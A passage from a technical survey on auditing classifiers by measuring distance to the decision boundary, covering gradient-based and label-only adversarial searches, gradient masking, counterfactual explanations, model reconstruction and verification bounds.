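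Brau and colleagues report that DeepFool takes about three steps, and that K steps with C classes require 2CK forward and backward passes. They also stress that DeepFool stops at the first point with a different label, which isn't guaranteed to be near the closest one. Sometimes it finds no such point, in which case Mickisch and colleagues add random noise to the image and try again. The resulting distance is still an upper bound on the distance to the boundary only if the auditor measures it from the original image, so that it includes the noise.

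A penalty search, such as Carlini and Wagner's attack, minimises the length of the change plus c times the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival, with the lead counted as zero once the rival is ahead. Choosing c is difficult. On the ellipse, the lead at (1, 0) is 0.75, so the sum is 0.75c with no change and 0.816 at the nearest boundary point. The sum is smallest at (1, 0) if c is below about 1.09, and at the nearest boundary point if c is above that. But a search that moves downhill from (1, 0) won't leave that point unless c exceeds 2, because a small first step adds its full length to the sum and reduces the lead by only half that length. The search therefore has to run many times with different values of c. Brau and colleagues used 12 rounds of halving with up to 10,000 steps in each.

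Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) avoids choosing c. It fixes a radius, takes a gradient step that makes the original label less likely, and then moves the result back onto the sphere of that radius around the input. If the label has changed, it shrinks the radius; otherwise it expands it. In the ellipse example, suppose the radius is 0.9. Moving that distance from (1, 0) along the x-axis leads to (1.9, 0), where the score is −0.10 and the label is unchanged. But a point at the same radius and 68 degrees from the axis has a score of 0.14, so a search that can change direction will find it and shrink the radius towards 0.816. A search that starts exactly at (1, 0) needs a small sideways push first, because the gradient has no sideways component anywhere on the axis. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) extends the idea to other norms.

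Yousefzadeh and O'Leary find the closest flip point by constrained optimisation. A solver minimises the distance to the input while keeping the two classes' outputs equal and no other output greater. At a solution, the gradient at the boundary point, not at the input, must lie along the line between the two points. On the ellipse, four points meet this condition. Two are the nearest points, and the others are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), at distances 1 and 3. A solver can therefore stop at (2, 0), where the distance is 22% too long.

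Each of these searches ends at a single point on or just past the boundary, so it gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Proving that no closer point exists requires formal verification. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used it in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to construct changes that are provably the smallest possible.

The averages that Brau and colleagues report for four image classifiers show how much the extra computation helps. The classifiers identify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

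| Search | Passes | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line search for each rival | about 17 per class | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 |
| DeepFool | 2 or 3 per class | 1.526 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1.516 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.287 | 0.281 | 0.338 | 1.343 |
| Penalty search | 30,000 to 51,000 | 1.198 | 0.261 | 0.289 | 1.262 |
| Shortest of the last three, image by image | – | 1.172 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 1.204 |

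DDN comes within 10% to 20% of the best distance found, with at most a thirtieth of the penalty search's computation. The penalty search is the best single method on all four datasets, but the last row is lower still because a method needing much less computation found a closer point on some images. The averages cover only correctly classified images fairly near the boundary (within 2.0 for MNIST and GTSRB and within 0.5 for the other two). A single line search that uses the strongest rival at each point takes less computation than one search per rival, but it raises the average GTSRB distance from 1.667 to 2.221.

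### How far off the estimates were on one network

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested the first-order estimate on a network they trained to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network had 12 hidden layers and took 200 wavelet coefficients as input instead of pixels. These coefficients are numbers that summarise an image's coarse and fine structure. The network's units used a smooth function, so the score has no kinks, and it classified 84% of new images correctly. For each image, they compared the estimate with the distance to the closest flip point.

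The estimated distances were too short, by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away. For scale, one image in the paper is 0.178 from its closest flip point and another is 2.14. An auditor who relied on these estimates would have judged many decisions far more fragile than they were.

Searching along the same direction did much better. The distance to the first crossing averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For a flat boundary, that ratio would correspond to an error in direction of about 19 degrees. But for 7% of the data, the line left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary, so the search gave no usable answer. The angle between the gradient and the direction to the closest flip point tended to grow with distance, and the smallest angles grew roughly in proportion to distance.

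Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compute the network's outputs with softmax and define flip points in terms of those outputs, but they never state whether their first-order distance estimates linearised probabilities or logits. Their estimates were too short, which is weak evidence for logits, because linearising probabilities makes the estimate too long when the score is linear. When the score is curved, however, either choice could give a short estimate.

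The factor of 2 close to the boundary is harder to explain. A smooth score is almost linear over a short enough distance, so the estimates from logits and probabilities should both approach the true distance there. Either the score bends very sharply within 0.01 of the boundary, or the two calculations differ by some constant factor. The error grows with distance, as expected for a curved score, but the exact multiples are less reliable.

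The reference distances are not exact either. They come from a non-convex search with three optimisation packages and a purpose-built algorithm. These almost always found the same point, but in fewer than 5% of images one family of algorithms found a closer one. The solvers all start from the same image, so their agreement is reassuring but doesn't rule out closer boundary points that none of them reached. If such points exist, the first-order estimates were more accurate than reported and the line searches were less accurate.

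The results of Brau and colleagues suggest that the 1.06 ratio does not hold for other networks. In their table, the distance found by line search exceeds the best distance found by an average of 25% on MNIST, 38% on GTSRB, 51% on Fashion-MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Their networks take whole images as input and have at least ten classes, while the earlier test used 200 coefficients and two classes. Neither paper isolates the effect of either difference.

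Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also compared their search with one that makes the other label as likely as possible within a fixed radius. With the radius set at 0.5, this search returned a changed image 0.494 away from an original whose closest flip point was 0.178 away. The directions from the original to these two points differed by only 12.7 degrees. Most of the extra distance arose because the search was not designed to stop at the boundary, which the line from the original to the changed image crossed much earlier. For the image 2.14 from its closest flip point, no such search within 0.5 found anything, so a preset radius of 0.5 suited neither image.

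### When the gradient direction is provably good enough

Brau and colleagues prove that the line search estimates the distance to the boundary to within a constant factor when the input is close enough to it. Let d be the true distance and t the distance along the gradient to the first crossing. For any ρ strictly between √2 and 2, there is a radius σ such that d ≤ t ≤ ρd for every input within σ of the boundary.

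The proof relies on two facts. First, close to the boundary, the gradient at an input is nearly parallel to the gradient at the nearest boundary point, so the search moves in roughly the right direction. Second, a small enough piece of the boundary fits between two close parallel planes, so a line in that direction must soon cross it. The flatter the boundary is, the more the direction can be wrong, up to 45 degrees when the boundary is very nearly flat.

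The theorem assumes that the score is infinitely differentiable, is positive outside some large ball, and has a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary. The best trade-off in the proof is at ρ ≈ 1.461, which gives a guaranteed radius of about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives there. A linear score's second derivatives are zero, so its radius is unlimited.

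The ellipse meets all three assumptions. Its smallest gradient near the boundary is about 0.97 and its largest second derivative is 2, which gives a radius of about 0.065. The point (1, 0) is more than twelve times that distance from the boundary, but t/d there is 1.22, still below 1.461, so the guarantee is cautious, at least for this ellipse.

If σ were known, an auditor could use a line search to certify a lower bound on an input's distance to the boundary, using one gradient and a few forward passes. Since t is never less than d, a result below σ shows that the input is within the radius, and d is then at least t/1.461.

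The value of σ depends on the smallest gradient and the largest second derivative over a whole neighbourhood of the boundary, and Brau and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best value would require knowing everywhere the score is stationary. The smoothness assumption also fails for many networks, including two of their own that use max-pooling, which has kinks. They reply that one can treat such a network as an approximation of a smooth function. The theorem then applies, but it may not be useful, because a smooth function that follows a kink closely has a very large second derivative, which may shrink the guaranteed radius to almost nothing.

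Brau and colleagues therefore replaced the theoretical radius with a measured one in their experiments. For a random 60% of the test images, they recorded the smallest distance at which t exceeded 1.461 times the best distance found. This was 0.59 for MNIST, 0.58 for GTSRB, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST. They then ran four attacks on each image, restricted to changes no larger than t/1.461. Within the measured radius, no attack succeeded on MNIST or GTSRB, but a few did on the other two datasets (one image for each according to the text, but three and five according to a figure caption).

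A separate check compared the supposed lower bound, t/1.461, with the best distance found for 715 to 970 images per dataset, all within the measured radius. The bound failed for one to four images per dataset, or between 0.12% and 0.54%. These failure rates are low for a calculation that takes so little computation, and an auditor could reasonably use it to decide which inputs to study further. It is not a certificate, because a radius measured on some images is not guaranteed to hold for others.

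### Which search to use

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of published attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks designed for a fixed radius, they doubled or halved the radius to find the smallest one that worked.

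The score compares each attack's results with the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. An attack gets 100 if it matches that distance on every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial example within the largest of those distances. For Euclidean distance, DDN ranked first on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored 92.9, the same as a fixed-radius attack called APGD, and FMN scored 90.8. The two DeepFool implementations among the five lowest-ranked entries scored 40.6 and 32.3.

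DeepFool looks much worse here than in the table above, where its average distances were 22% to 30% longer than the best found. The two results don't contradict each other, because the scores here are not ratios of distances. Four of the five CIFAR-10 networks also had some defence against small changes, which may make a method with so few steps less adequate. DeepFool does take little compute. Its better implementation used about 511 of its 2,000 passes and took 21 seconds, compared with 278 seconds for DDN.

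The results depended as much on the software as on the method. For the ℓ₁ norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 in its original version and about 26 in another library, where it restarted from five random points by default and ran out of passes before it could try smaller radii. On ImageNet, the original did badly, scoring 36.2 for Euclidean distance against 95.9 for a version that minimized a different loss function. Some programs also return the last point they visit instead of the closest one. An audit report that gives only an attack's name therefore leaves out much of what determines the measured distances.

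No attack reached 100 on average, so combining several gives shorter distances than using any one alone. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a fixed number of passes among seven search methods. They chose the divisions using 17 networks with defences and tested them on 13 others. For Euclidean distance, the average score on the test networks rose from 98.8 with 4,000 passes per image to 99.6 with 12,000. Their Euclidean combinations gave no passes to DDN, the best single method in AttackBench, because a method helps a combination by finding closer points on the images where the other methods do poorly.

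Even a standard test can miss nearby boundary points. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, left 20.3% of images correctly classified when it searched within a Euclidean distance of 3. The 12,000-pass combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack missed a boundary point within that distance for nearly one image in twenty.

Scionis and colleagues point out that more passes can only shorten the distances found, so they suggest rejecting a new network if a quick search already makes it look less robust than an established network that has had the full search. This is sound as a comparison with the established network's current figures, but those are also upper bounds, and a better search might lower them.

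### Gradients that hide the boundary

All these comparisons assume that the gradient helps locate the boundary. In gradient masking, the gradients are flat or misleading, so searches fail or find only distant points, and the boundary looks farther away than it is. Masking can happen by accident, and a model's owner can also cause it without changing how the model behaves.

The accidental kind often comes from scores that level off. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) attributes vanishingly small gradients to a network's output leveling off far from the boundary. Rounding can turn these small gradients into exact zeros. In single precision, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of one rounds to one, which happens once the logit difference exceeds about 17. The usual formula for the slope of a two-class probability p is proportional to p(1 − p),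 so it then gives exactly zero. The logits may still have a usable gradient.

Rounding the inputs has a similar effect. If a model rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before it computes a linear score, the gradient with respect to the original input is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search doesn't take a single step. But rounding changes each feature by at most 0.05, so the boundary hardly moves. An auditor who treats the failed search as evidence of robustness would be badly wrong.

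Gradients can also be large and point the wrong way. Suppose a one-feature score is x + 0.1 sin(100x). The sine term changes the score by at most 0.1, and the label changes only within 0.06 of zero. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which is negative at about 47% of inputs. At x = 5 the slope is −7.8, so the first-order estimate puts the boundary 0.63 to the right, although it is about 4.9 to the left. A search that follows this slope gets stuck in the nearest local minimum of the score.

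Defences that appeared to make networks robust have often failed under better attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks had already broken over half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. When a search finds no nearby boundary point, the boundary may be far away or the search may have been bad, and the result looks the same either way.

Several checks help to tell them apart. The simplest is to remove the limit on distance. If the model gives other labels anywhere in the permitted input range, a working search should eventually find one. Cinà and colleagues therefore treat any success rate below 100% without a distance limit as a sign that the attack has been applied incorrectly. In their tests, one attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images without the limit.

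An auditor can also check the gradient search without using gradients, by repeatedly halving the segment between the original input and an input with a different label to locate a boundary point. If this point is closer to the original input than the one the gradient search found, the gradient search has failed. Repeating the check with many differently labeled inputs makes it stricter. Other searches that use only labels are more thorough than halving, and gradient masking cannot affect them because they don't use gradients.

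The auditor can also change the search itself by switching from probabilities to logits, starting from several random points, or replacing a rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Any point found this way can then be tested on the original model. If the distance drops a lot after such a change, the earlier figure was too high. Inspecting the gradients directly also helps, because a gradient that is exactly zero, or that changes completely after a tiny movement, is a poor guide to the boundary.

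Agreement among gradient searches is weaker evidence than it appears, because obscured gradients can make them all fail. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench has a defence that obscures gradients. AttackBench scores each attack on that network against the best of the other gradient-based attacks, so an attack could score close to 100 even if they all missed a much closer boundary. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations also do not faithfully evaluate models with obscured gradients or non-differentiable parts.

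## Measuring distance from labels alone

An auditor who sees only labels can still tell whether a point is on the same side of the boundary as the original input. With enough of these comparisons, the auditor can locate a point on the boundary, work out which way the boundary runs near it, and find boundary points closer to the original input. Security researchers developed these methods as attacks, but an auditor can use them to measure an input's distance to the boundary.

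### Bisection

Bisection starts from two inputs with different labels. The auditor queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries shrink an interval of length 1 to about a thousandth, and twenty to about a millionth.

This precision can mislead, because the result depends heavily on the second input. For the ellipse from the previous section, x²/4 + y² = 1, the input (1, 0) is 0.816 from the boundary. Bisection from (1, 2) ends at (1, 0.866), a distance of 0.866, while bisection from (−3, 0) ends at (−2, 0), a distance of 3. Both are valid upper bounds, but the second is more than three times the true distance.

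With few features, an auditor can search in all directions at once. *Smoothing the Black-Box* samples a cloud of points around each input, moves to the nearest one with a different label, and repeats with a smaller cloud. For 1,000 inputs, clouds of 1,000 points and ten rounds, this takes about ten million queries. Another version groups inputs into small clusters that share one cloud. With ten inputs per cluster, it needs only 101,000 queries, but its distances are coarser because it skips the refining rounds. Both versions work on any classifier, including random forests, which have no useful gradients.

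### Estimating the normal

To move from one boundary point to a closer one, the auditor needs the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate it by making small random changes, here called probes. Let x be a boundary point, u₁ to u_B random vectors of length one, and δ a small length. Let φ be 1 if a point's label differs from the original input's label and −1 if it is the same. The estimate is

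(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.

The method adds the directions of the probes that change the label and subtracts the directions of the others. Components along the boundary tend to cancel, and components across it add up.

For the linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the input (3, 4), the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the auditor tries four probes from that point, one in each direction along each axis. The two that increase a feature keep the original label, and the two that decrease one change it. Adding the unit directions that change the label and subtracting those that keep it gives (−2, −2), which is only 8 degrees from the true direction, (−0.6, −0.8).

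The boundary's normal is much harder to estimate when there are more features. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) approximates the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals. For n probes around a point exactly on the boundary in d dimensions, with error-free labels, the formula becomes 1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n)).

| Input | Features | Typical error after 100 probes | Probes needed for an error of 45° |
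|---|---|---|---|
| Short loan application | 20 | 29° | 30 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 74° | 1,230 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 82° | 4,820 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 89° | 236,000 |

An estimate 82 degrees off is still useful because its component along the normal is about 0.14, compared with about 0.02 for a single random direction, and the search can repeat the step many times. Making the probes perpendicular to one another also reduces the error when there are few features. A formula in Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, gives a typical error of 36 degrees for 20 perpendicular probes of a 20-feature input, compared with 51 degrees for 20 independent ones.

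The estimate is also biased because the boundary bends within the length of a probe, and adding more probes cannot remove this bias. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true normal is at least 1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8g²), where g is the length of the score's gradient at the boundary point and L is an upper bound on how fast that gradient changes nearby. At (1, 0.866) on the ellipse, this allows an error of up to 19 degrees for probes of length 0.1 and 2 degrees for probes of length 0.01. As d grows, probes have to shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep the bound equally tight.

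Probes can also be too short to cross the boundary, because bisection stops slightly to one side of it. The classifier then gives them all the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore set the probe length to the current distance divided by the input dimension d, and continue bisection until the interval is d^(−3/2) of its original length. This takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet one, so the number of queries grows slowly with dimension.

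When the starting point is a little off the boundary, one label is more common than the other, which adds variance. Chen and colleagues reduce this variance by subtracting the average of φ from each value. If 90 of 100 probes change the label, the average is 0.8, so those 90 get a weight of 0.2 each and the other 10 get −1.8 each. The 10 rare results then have as much total weight as the 90 common ones.

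### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump combines these parts into a search. For an image, it first adds random noise until the label changes, then bisects back towards the original to reach the boundary. It estimates the normal there and steps along it, away from the original label's region. The first step is as long as the current distance from the original, and each later step is a smaller fraction of the distance at that point. If a step lands back on the original label, the method halves the step until the label differs. It then bisects towards the original again, which usually gives a closer boundary point.

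On the ellipse, with exact normals and a start at (1, 0.866), the distance falls from 0.866 to 0.838, 0.828 and then 0.823 over three rounds. The true distance is 0.816. Most of the queries are used to estimate the normal, which takes 100√t probes in round t, so 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 image are enough for only about five rounds.

The method grew out of the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The Boundary Attack starts from an input with a different label and proposes random changes that bring it closer to the original. It keeps a change if the label still differs from the original's and discards it otherwise. The discarded proposals contain information about where the boundary is, and HopSkipJump uses that information. Chen and colleagues report these median Euclidean distances, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

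| Images and method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

For an auditor, the differences across each row matter as much as those between the methods. The ImageNet model's measured distance fell by a factor of nearly 12 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, though the model itself didn't change, and the search had still not settled after 25,000. For large images, a distance reported without its query budget is therefore almost meaningless. Giving two models the same budget makes the comparison fairer, but one model's boundary may still be easier to search.

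Given enough queries, a search using only labels can get nearly as close as one using gradients on small images. Chen and colleagues also tested a harder task, in which the search must reach a preset label. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based search reached an average distance of 0.33. HopSkipJump reached a median of 0.41 with 5,000 queries and 0.21 with 20,000, though medians and averages aren't strictly comparable. On ImageNet the gap remained large, at 0.96 with gradients and 10.95 with 20,000 label queries.

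Attacks that see only a model's labels sometimes outperform attacks that use its gradients. On an MNIST network with adversarial training, HopSkipJump used 50,000 queries per image and changed the label of 11.0% of images without altering any pixel by more than 0.3. A standard gradient-based attack changed the label of 7.4%.

### Getting closer with fewer queries

ARS-OPT, a method by Xu and colleagues, has the best results in 2025–2026. It treats the distance to the boundary along a ray from the original input as a function of the ray's direction, and looks for the direction that minimises it. Computing this distance takes a full bisection, but the auditor can check whether a slightly different direction is better with one query, by going the same distance along the new ray and checking the label. If the label is the original one, the boundary is farther away in that direction. ARS-OPT also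 uses momentum, estimating the slope at a point ahead of the current direction, based on earlier movements.

A version called ARS-OPT-S draws its probes from a 9,408-dimensional space instead of the full image space. On Swin Transformer, an ImageNet classifier, its mean distance was 10.61 after 4,000 queries and 3.99 after 10,000. HopSkipJump's was 10.64 after 10,000. On another classifier, Inception-v4, ARS-OPT-S reached 3.92 and HopSkipJump 11.65, but QEBA, an older method that also restricts its probes, did slightly better at 3.66. Xu and colleagues ran these tests themselves.

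The smallest distances came from PARS-OPT, a variant that uses the gradients of other models trained on the same task. With two of these substitutes, it reached 3.05 on Inception-v4 and 3.23 on Swin Transformer after 10,000 queries. An auditor can use substitutes safely because every boundary point is checked against the audited model's own labels. A poor substitute wastes queries but cannot make the upper bound false. *GuidedRay* (2026), a later method for reaching a preset label, needs only labels and example images with that label, not substitutes.

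Restricting the probes is also safe in this sense, though the search may miss closer boundary points outside the restricted space. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) averages probes by label much as HopSkipJump does, but applies them to a compressed code, which a network turns into image changes.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Even with unlimited queries, the search can stop at the wrong boundary point. Chen and colleagues prove that their method, if given exact normals, converges to a point where the normal lies along the line to the original input. As in the previous section, points other than the nearest can meet this condition. For example, the earlier classifier gives the first label to values between 20 and 80. If the input is 30, a search that starts from 90 finds the boundary at 80 and stays there, reporting a distance of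 50 instead of 10. Starting from many different inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Rounding can also return a boundary example to its original class. Most image files store each pixel at one of 256 levels, which are 1/255 apart. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports that many boundary examples from a version of HopSkipJump changed back when saved in this form. An auditor can often fix this by moving the example slightly further past the boundary and checking the saved image.

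The problem is worse if the system accepts only rounded images during the search. At a distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 image, HopSkipJump's probes have length 1/3,072, less than a tenth of one pixel level, so rounding would erase nearly all of them. The auditor would need longer probes, which increase the bias. Ages in whole years and incomes in whole dollars cause the same problem.

Some systems give random answers, either as a defence or because several models share the queries. One wrong label early in a bisection can send the search to a stretch with no boundary, and if 5% of labels are wrong, 18 queries have a 60% chance of including at least one error. Averaging over probes is much less sensitive to wrong labels. At this error rate, by the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, it needs only about 23% more probes for the same accuracy.

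In MNIST tests by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, randomly changing 5% of labels raised HopSkipJump's median distance from 0.006 to 0.022, and changing 10% raised it to 0.036. (These figures are on a different scale from those in the table above.) Querying each point three times and taking the majority label reduced the distances to 0.007 and 0.013, but took about three times as many queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the distance at 0.006 by replacing bisection with a search that estimates the error rate as it runs and chooses each query based on how much information it is expected to provide.

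Owners can also limit the number of queries. Chen and colleagues mention a Google image service that allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries for one image take 11 minutes, and an audit of 1,000 images takes nearly eight days. They add that a system may block long runs of similar queries as suspected fraud, or return "unknown" for inputs near the boundary. If a search counts "unknown" as a different label, it finds the edge of the unknown region, which is closer to the input than the original boundary.

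### What a richer answer is worth

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the owner supplied the nearest boundary point. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries this would save. In its setting, the owner keeps the model secret but answers each query with a label and an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as a postcode, meaning that changing this feature alone can change the label.

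Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of all such pairs get different labels, the auditor must test 299 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the classifier is linear, the auditor can instead learn its weights from labels, using a number of queries proportional to the number of features.

With a counterfactual explanation, here the closest input with a different label, an auditor needs only one query to check whether a linear classifier uses a given feature. The change from the input to its counterfactual is parallel to the weights, so the classifier uses the feature exactly when the feature's value changes. The auditor doesn't have to learn the whole classifier for this check, and Yadav and colleagues stress that an audit can often stop before that point.

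The result depends on the classifier being linear. For the score min(x₁, x₂) and the input (3, 4), the nearest boundary point is (0, 4), so x₂ doesn't change. But lowering x₂ alone to −1 changes the label, so a one-query audit would wrongly conclude that the label doesn't depend on x₂. The distance also has to be Euclidean. In the ℓ₁ norm, the nearest boundary point to (3, 4) for the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is (3, −1), which leaves x₁ unchanged even though its weight is 3.

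Other explanations save fewer queries. For a decision tree, which classifies by a series of tests on single features, the owner can return the tests that an input went through. The worst-case number of queries then grows with the size of the tree, but the averages were much lower. On one tree trained on income data, the audit took 11 queries on average, compared with 248 for random testing. On a tree for classifying forest cover, it took 2, compared with 9 for random testing.

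All these results assume that the owner answers truthfully. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor cannot detect an owner who answers every query using a different model, and suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. Even an owner who answers truthfully could change the model after the audit.

If the labels are true but the counterfactuals may not be, one query confirms that a counterfactual's label differs from the input's. Confirming that it is the closest such point is harder. Yadav and colleagues propose sampling the ball around the input that reaches as far as the counterfactual. Any sample with a different label from the input would prove that a closer counterfactual exists. If the boundary is flat and the owner overstates the distance by 25%, about 5% of samples would have a different label with two features, but only about 2 in 10²⁴ would with a hundred. Estimating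 the boundary's normal at the counterfactual is a better test, because at the closest point in Euclidean distance the normal is parallel to the line to the input. If the owner offered (3, −1) as the closest point to (3, 4), the normal there would be 37 degrees away from that line, so a closer point must exist.

### What the owner gives away

Outsiders can use the same answers to help copy the model. For a linear classifier, one exact answer is enough. For a curved boundary, each nearest boundary point gives a tangent, and several tangents can enclose a convex region. If the region is a circle, four evenly spaced tangents form a square with 27% too much area. Eight tangents reduce the excess to 5.5% and sixteen to 1.3%, so doubling the number of answers cuts the error to about a quarter. With eleven features, the same improvement would take about a thousand times as many answers. *Model Reconstruction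 Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) uses the theory of such flat-sided shapes to relate the error of a copy to the number of counterfactuals.

Dissanayake and Dutta also describe a common mistake in copying a classifier. Suppose a lender approves incomes of 50 or more, and the copier knows of a refusal at 40 and its counterfactual at 50. A copy that treats the counterfactual as an ordinary approval might put the boundary midway, at 45, and approve people the lender refuses. They train the copy with a penalty that treats counterfactuals differently from ordinary examples, and report that it agrees with the original more often on several datasets.

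Yadav and colleagues measured a related reduction in queries with anchors, which are boxes around an input within which the label stays the same. Their auditor works by learning a linear model's weights, so its progress also shows how quickly an outsider could copy the model. On the income data, typical anchors gave more accurate weights with less than half as many queries. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, copies trained on distances that an outsider can estimate from labels generally matched the original better than copies trained on the labels themselves when training points were limited. Estimating each distance took extra queries, however.

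Copying a model can serve the public interest. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) rebuild models from a limited set of counterfactuals so that third parties can check them for unfair treatment of groups without further access. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that a copy would let applicants gauge their chances without filing a formal application, which can affect their credit score. For owners who want an audit without a copy, Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing it. They leave the design of such an audit to future work.

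## Distances that can be guaranteed

The searches in the last two sections give only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. A lower bound requires a proof that the classifier assigns the same class to every input within some radius of the original.

### Bracketing the distance

Suppose a small network has two features and the score f = 3 − 4·max(0, x₁) − 3·max(0, x₂), where each max(0, ·) is a ReLU. At the input (−0.15, 0.2), the score is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, so the network gives the first label. The ReLU for x₁ is off, so small changes in x₁ have no effect and the gradient is (0, −3). A line search along the gradient therefore changes only x₂ and finds the boundary at (−0.15, 1), a distance of 0.8.

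Suppose a certificate also rules out any boundary point within 0.3. The boundary distance is then between 0.3 and 0.8, which is precise enough for some questions but not others. If errors in the recorded data are at most 0.2 long, none of them can change the decision. If they can have any direction and any length up to 1, some error would change it. If the limit is 0.5 instead, the auditor can't tell whether any error would change the decision without a better search or a better certificate.

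Comparisons between people work the same way. An applicant whose distance is between 0.9 and 1.5 is certainly farther from the boundary than this applicant, but one whose distance is between 0.5 and 1.2 may be nearer or farther. Averaging a group's lower bounds and its upper bounds gives a range that contains the group's average distance. The bounds prove that two groups' averages differ only if their ranges don't overlap.

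None of these bounds shows that a label is correct. If the model wrongly refuses an applicant with a certificate of 0.3, it also refuses everyone within a distance of 0.3 of that applicant.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a distance

Many lower bounds come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a classifier's label stays the same within a given radius of an input. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds a proof or returns a counterexample, an input within the radius with a different label. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

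Brau and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a complete verifier can measure distance by bisection on the radius. In the example, the auditor starts with the bracket from 0.3 to 0.8 and tests a radius of 0.55. The verifier finds a proof, so the lower bound rises to 0.55. At 0.675 it finds a counterexample, so the upper bound falls to 0.675 or less. Each answer at least halves the bracket, and seven answers make it narrower than 0.004. If a call runs out of time, neither bound moves, and the auditor can try a smaller radius.

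The verifier also has to use the right norm. Many verifiers work with boxes, which are balls in the maximum norm. A box that extends ε from its centre in every feature contains the Euclidean ball of radius ε, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. But the guaranteed radius can be much smaller than the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 features, a proof for changes of up to 1/255 per feature guarantees a Euclidean distance of only 0.004, although the corners of the box are 0.217 away.

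### Exact distances for ReLU networks

Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the score of a ReLU network is linear. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and within each region the distance to the boundary is easy to compute. The example has two ReLUs and therefore four regions, one for each quadrant. Where both features are positive, the score is 3 − 4x₁ − 3x₂, and the nearest boundary point to the input is (0.33, 0.56), which is 0.6 away. No boundary point in the other quadrants is closer, so this is the exact distance. The gradient search missed this point because x₁ had no effect on the score at the starting input.

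This approach soon becomes impractical if it has to examine every pattern. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that general-purpose logic solvers may consider every case, whereas Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every quantity in the network, even if some values break the ReLU rule. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how Reluplex then repairs one ReLU at a time, which may break other constraints. If it has to split on a ReLU, it creates one problem with that ReLU on and another with it off.

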